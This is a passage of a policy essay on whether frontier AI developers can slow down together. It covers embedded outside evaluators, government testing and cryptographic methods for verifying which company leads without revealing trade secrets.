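A three-month pause would then require a measured lead of only 4 months over a Chinese rival, instead of 13 over an American one. The difference comes entirely from trusting Amodei's estimate, and the calculation leaves out secret programmes. It still explains why people who want a slowdown often call for the leading companies to slow down together.

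### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei made such a call in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This fits the calculation above, since a company that can't be sure it is ahead takes a large risk by slowing down alone.

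The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise by AI developers to release better products more slowly could look like one. Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Their claims are unproven, but the lawsuit gives executives a reason to say less in public about slowing down, which would leave each company with less evidence that the others intend to do so.

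A company can slow down without an agreement, and Anthropic took some steps to do so in November. It postponed its next pretraining run and paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on future ones.

Holding back releases costs Anthropic revenue and makes it look further behind, but its internal models stay as good as they were. The later pretraining run could shorten its lead by up to six weeks. The waiting period should shorten it by less than two weeks per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

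Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to do what it thought right. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does this, but objects to its wider strategy. Anthropic races towards superintelligence partly to set an example of good practice, and its racing pushes others to race as well. If its example falls well short of what safety requires, as thezvi believes, it does not justify the racing.

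### Washington's refusal

NDTV reports that President Trump has told AI companies that American developers must not slow down, because "whoever wins AI, wins". His main concern is that China would get ahead. His administration has accepted a voluntary agreement in which leading companies promise to police themselves, but the agreement does not ask them to delay.

Trump's argument depends on the idea that someone can win AI for good. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but it rejects that idea and describes the rivalry as a continuing contest without a finish line. It still thinks a narrow lead is dangerous, because companies in a close race would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants a large lead partly so that companies and governments can be more cautious.

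But a large national lead wouldn't trigger Anthropic's own promise to delay. The policy refers to any competitor, so if the United States were two years ahead of China and OpenAI were two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic would have no duty to delay. The lead over China would allow American companies to be cautious together, but they would still need a way to agree on it.

To support the view that China is racing, NDTV cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. NDTV's own count for the main American developers was at least 10 to 12 models and variants. These counts don't show who is ahead, because a minor update counts as much as a new flagship. If Amodei's estimate of the gap is right, American companies could lose three months and still be 3 to 9 months ahead, provided Chinese developers didn't speed up. Trump's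 conclusion holds only if the gap is much smaller or if losing any time at all could decide the contest.

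## Ways to verify who is ahead without giving away secrets

Trump and Amodei both base their arguments on a gap between American and Chinese models that nobody has measured directly. American developers don't know how far apart their own best models are either. To measure those gaps, someone would have to compare the companies' internal models without revealing any company's secrets to the others.

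### An evaluator with access to several developers

METR has come closest to verifying who is ahead without giving away secrets. For an exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave it unpublished information about capabilities, internal use and the pace of progress. METR therefore had much of what it would have needed to rank the four companies, but it published no ranking and says it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety.

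METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it. But for a later post on GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, METR needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned such changes only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. To protect its working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information.

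If a developer could withdraw from an evaluation unnoticed, it would damage a ranking more than a risk report. Suppose five developers join, and the one with the best internal model leaves to hide its lead from rivals. The evaluator publishes a ranking of the other four, and readers can't tell that the real leader is missing. A developer that expects to come last has just as good a reason to leave. An evaluator could prevent unnoticed withdrawals by naming the participants before testing starts, so that readers would see if one dropped out.

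A company could also take part but submit a weaker model than its best. An evaluator that tests models remotely is unlikely to notice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release isn't enough even for safety, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. That access would also help evaluators find out whether the company has a better model.

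### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October Anthropic went further with METR, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

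Anthropic has set up three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, apart from narrow redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| 3 (METR) | About what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Much the same as level 2 |

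Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it finds.

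OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with access to versions of the model from different points in training. Neither assignment involves comparing OpenAI with other developers.

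An evaluator's independence matters even more for a ranking than for a safety review, because a developer that came second would have to trust the verdict. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR takes no payment, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider it too close to Anthropic.

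METR now has agreements with both companies, but the information barrier around its Anthropic team should stop anyone from comparing the two sets of scores. The companies could allow one exception, in which the embedded team at each company runs the same test under the same rules and gives a single score to a neutral third party, who publishes only which company scored higher. Embedded teams are well placed to do this because they can check that they are testing their company's best model.

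Such a ranking would leave out every developer that refused to take part, and probably all the Chinese ones. METR lists its past assessments of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models as having had no company involvement.

### What governments see

A government could judge who is ahead with more authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute does the same. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results alongside those of competing models. The British institute's comparison of GPT-5.5's and Mythos's hacking abilities also came close to a ranking.

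The developer still decides which model to send and when. An institute that tests models before release might never see one like Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. The institutes also focus on security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, so the developer with the best scores on their tests could be behind in AI research. They can compare foreign models too, but usually only after release. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, using versions that DeepSeek had already published.

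Some laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, cover internal models directly. The Act took effect in January 2026, and its strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including the risks of using models internally. They must also summarize their assessments of those internal risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Competitors can't obtain the summaries through a public-records request.

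The threshold may already be too high, since according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train. California also counts the compute used for later finetuning and reinforcement learning, which might put some of them above the threshold. Any that stay below it aren't frontier models under the law, however capable they are.

New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

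The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. A company that plans to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training ends. But the AI Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. A developer that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research might therefore have to tell the Commission little about it.

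These laws require risk reports, which developers write themselves using methods they choose. A regulator couldn't tell who was ahead even after reading every filing.

### One hidden test for everyone

OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by log-perplexity would give regulators and rivals a common number. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, which would eventually become the first in a series, each tied to progress in monitoring, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity suits this purpose much better than training compute, because developers have recently gained so much from using compute more efficiently.

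Enforcing a shared limit would require measuring every developer the same way, which would also show how they rank in pretraining. Where the test takes place matters, because the test text must stay hidden from the developers and each developer's weights must stay hidden from everyone else.

| Where the model meets the text | What could leak |
|---|---|
| On the developer's computers | The text, which the developer could train on before the next test |
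| On the evaluator's computers | The weights, which a thief could copy |
| On sealed hardware that neither controls | Nothing, if the seal holds |

An evaluator could avoid the first leak by using each text only once. If it commissioned new code and prose in the week of the test, no model could have trained on them. All the developers would have to take the test at the same time, before the text could spread. Scores from different rounds wouldn't be comparable, because one round's text might be harder than another's. The ranking within each round would still be fair.

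Identical conditions also have to include the same limit on computing power for every developer. Without one, a developer could average the predictions of many large models, which usually lowers the loss, even if the combination was too slow and expensive to use for anything else. A perfectly run test would still not measure the work that developers do after pretraining, or the models of companies that didn't take part.

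### Comparing numbers in secret

Developers could compare their scores without showing them to anyone. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing anything else about their wealth.

Suppose two developers, Poplar and Rowan, rank their best models in six bands of capability, with 6 the highest. Poplar is in band 4 and Rowan is in band 3. Poplar sets out six locked boxes, numbered 1 to 6 to match the bands. It puts a note saying "Poplar is level or ahead" in each of boxes 1 to 4, and a note saying "Poplar is behind" in boxes 5 and 6. Rowan, alone in the room, can open only one box. It opens box 3, which matches its own band, and tells Poplar what the note says. Poplar doesn't learn which box Rowan opened, and Rowan doesn't see the other notes.

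Yao showed how to do this with public-key encryption, the technique that GCHQ discovered in secret:

1. Rowan picks a large random number and encrypts it with Poplar's public key. Only Poplar can decrypt the result.
2. Rowan subtracts 2 and sends Poplar the answer. The encrypted number is now the third in a run of six consecutive numbers that begins with the one Rowan sent.
3. Poplar decrypts all six. The third gives Rowan's random number and the rest give meaningless ones, but Poplar can't tell them apart.
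4. Poplar divides each result by a prime number of its choice and keeps the remainders. It leaves the first four alone, adds 1 to the last two, and sends Rowan the list and the prime.
5. Rowan divides its own random number by the prime. The remainder matches the third number on the list, so Poplar is level or ahead.

Poplar sends remainders because Rowan could otherwise encrypt the numbers on the list again and see which ones Poplar had changed. If Rowan had been in band 5, it would have subtracted 4 in the second step and checked the fifth number, which wouldn't have matched.

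Later methods work with longer numbers and more participants. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used such a method to set a price for sugar-beet contracts without showing anyone their individual bids. The calculation would be easy for four developers with one score each.

However, the method only compares the numbers that the developers enter and doesn't check them against real models. Rowan could enter 6 to convince Poplar that it was behind, or 1 to make Poplar relax.

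### Proving that the number is true

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, could make that connection. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight changes. It then runs the test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint earned a certain score. The score can stay encrypted and go straight into a comparison like Yao's.

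Researchers have proved claims about AI models without revealing the models' weights, though the models were much smaller than those at the frontier. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues showed how to prove a model's benchmark results this way. The same year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which can generate a proof in under 15 minutes that a given output came from a language model with 13 billion parameters.

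Suppose each such proof covers 2,000 tokens and takes 15 minutes on one processor, and proving time grows in proportion to the size of the model. A test of a million tokens would then need 500 proofs, which would take about five days for the 13-billion-parameter model. For a model that used a trillion parameters for each token, the same test would take about 400 days, or four days on 100 processors. A frontier developer could do that for a perplexity test. Scores on tasks where the model works for hours with other software would be far harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover many more tokens and the software too.

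Proving how a model was trained is further from practical use. Kaizen, a system also from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A developer therefore can't yet prove that it kept the test text out of a frontier model's training data. It can only prove that the model came first, by publishing the model's fingerprint before the text is written.

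The developer also has to see the test to produce the proof. Secure hardware can hide both the test and the weights. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can encrypt the data they are working on and sign a statement about which program they are running. In a 2024 benchmark, this slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this kind of private evaluation with Anthropic and the British institute, using a small open model in place of a secret one.

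The hardware is most vulnerable to someone with physical access. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could also undermine the signed statements that Nvidia's protected processors rely on. A developer that hosted the test on its own premises would have plenty of time for such an attack, so the machine would need to be somewhere that neither side controlled.

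Even flawless proofs and hardware would show only that a particular model earned a particular score, not that the developer has nothing better. Someone would still have to look inside the company to check that the fingerprint belonged to its best model, so cryptography would work best alongside embedded evaluators.

### What a bare ranking gives away

A comparison that reveals only which company is ahead still gives some information about the size of the gap. In the worked estimate, Company A's internal model was 4 months ahead of B's released model, and B's internal model was on average 3 months ahead of its released one, so A could expect to be ahead by 1 month. If a comparison confirms that A is ahead, A's expected lead rises to 2.4 months, because B's internal model can't be more than 4 months ahead of its released one. If B is ahead, A should expect to be 3 months behind.

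Repeated comparisons reveal more than a single one. A developer that lied about its own band could find a rival's exact band in three rounds by halving the possible range each time. A scheme would therefore have to limit how often developers could compare and require proof of every entry.

A comparison could also reveal less by reporting only whether any developer was at least six months ahead of the rest. That would still be useful because Anthropic's promise to delay depends partly on whether it has a significant lead. If no developer was that far ahead, nobody would learn the order, and a close runner-up would get no new reason to cut corners. A developer with a six-month lead would learn that it had room to slow down.

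Competition law could still be an obstacle. American courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information between competitors as a violation of the Sherman Act if it reduces competition. Until 2023, American agencies had guidelines, originally for health care, that described exchanges they would normally not challenge. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none of them could account for more than a quarter of any statistic, and it had to be impossible to identify a single company's figures.

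A current ranking of named developers would have failed several of those conditions. Waiting three months would remove one objection, but a two-month lead could have disappeared by then. A neutral umpire and a stated safety purpose would strengthen the companies' defence, but without a waiver the companies would still be taking a risk, particularly if they used the ranking to agree on slower releases.

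### When inspection exposes too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why rivals may fail to agree on inspections even if both would gain from an agreement. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but what they see can also help an enemy attack it. If verifying an agreement requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the states won't reach one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

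AI developers face a similar trade-off. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the talks over embedded evaluators told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The same conflict led Anthropic to heavily redact METR's study of its progress.

How much an inspection has to reveal depends on what it is checking. Inspectors under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A score from a sealed test would similarly show how capable a model was without revealing how its developer built it. But the score also would not reveal what caused the developer's progress, so developers may be able to verify who is ahead today but not who will be ahead next year.

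New START also depended on each side declaring where its missiles were. No voluntary scheme covers a secret government AI programme, because the government won't submit its model for testing and evaluators can't ask to test a model they don't know exists. Outsiders might still notice the programme's data centre if it is large enough.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about how to verify who is ahead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange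 best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The meeting on 19 November produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None of the announced terms requires either government to declare its projects, share scores or admit inspectors.

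Shared testing practices could be a first step towards comparable scores. The incident channel could reveal a secret programme only if a government reported an accident in that programme. Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. While both governments are competing for that lead, neither has much reason to show the other its progress.
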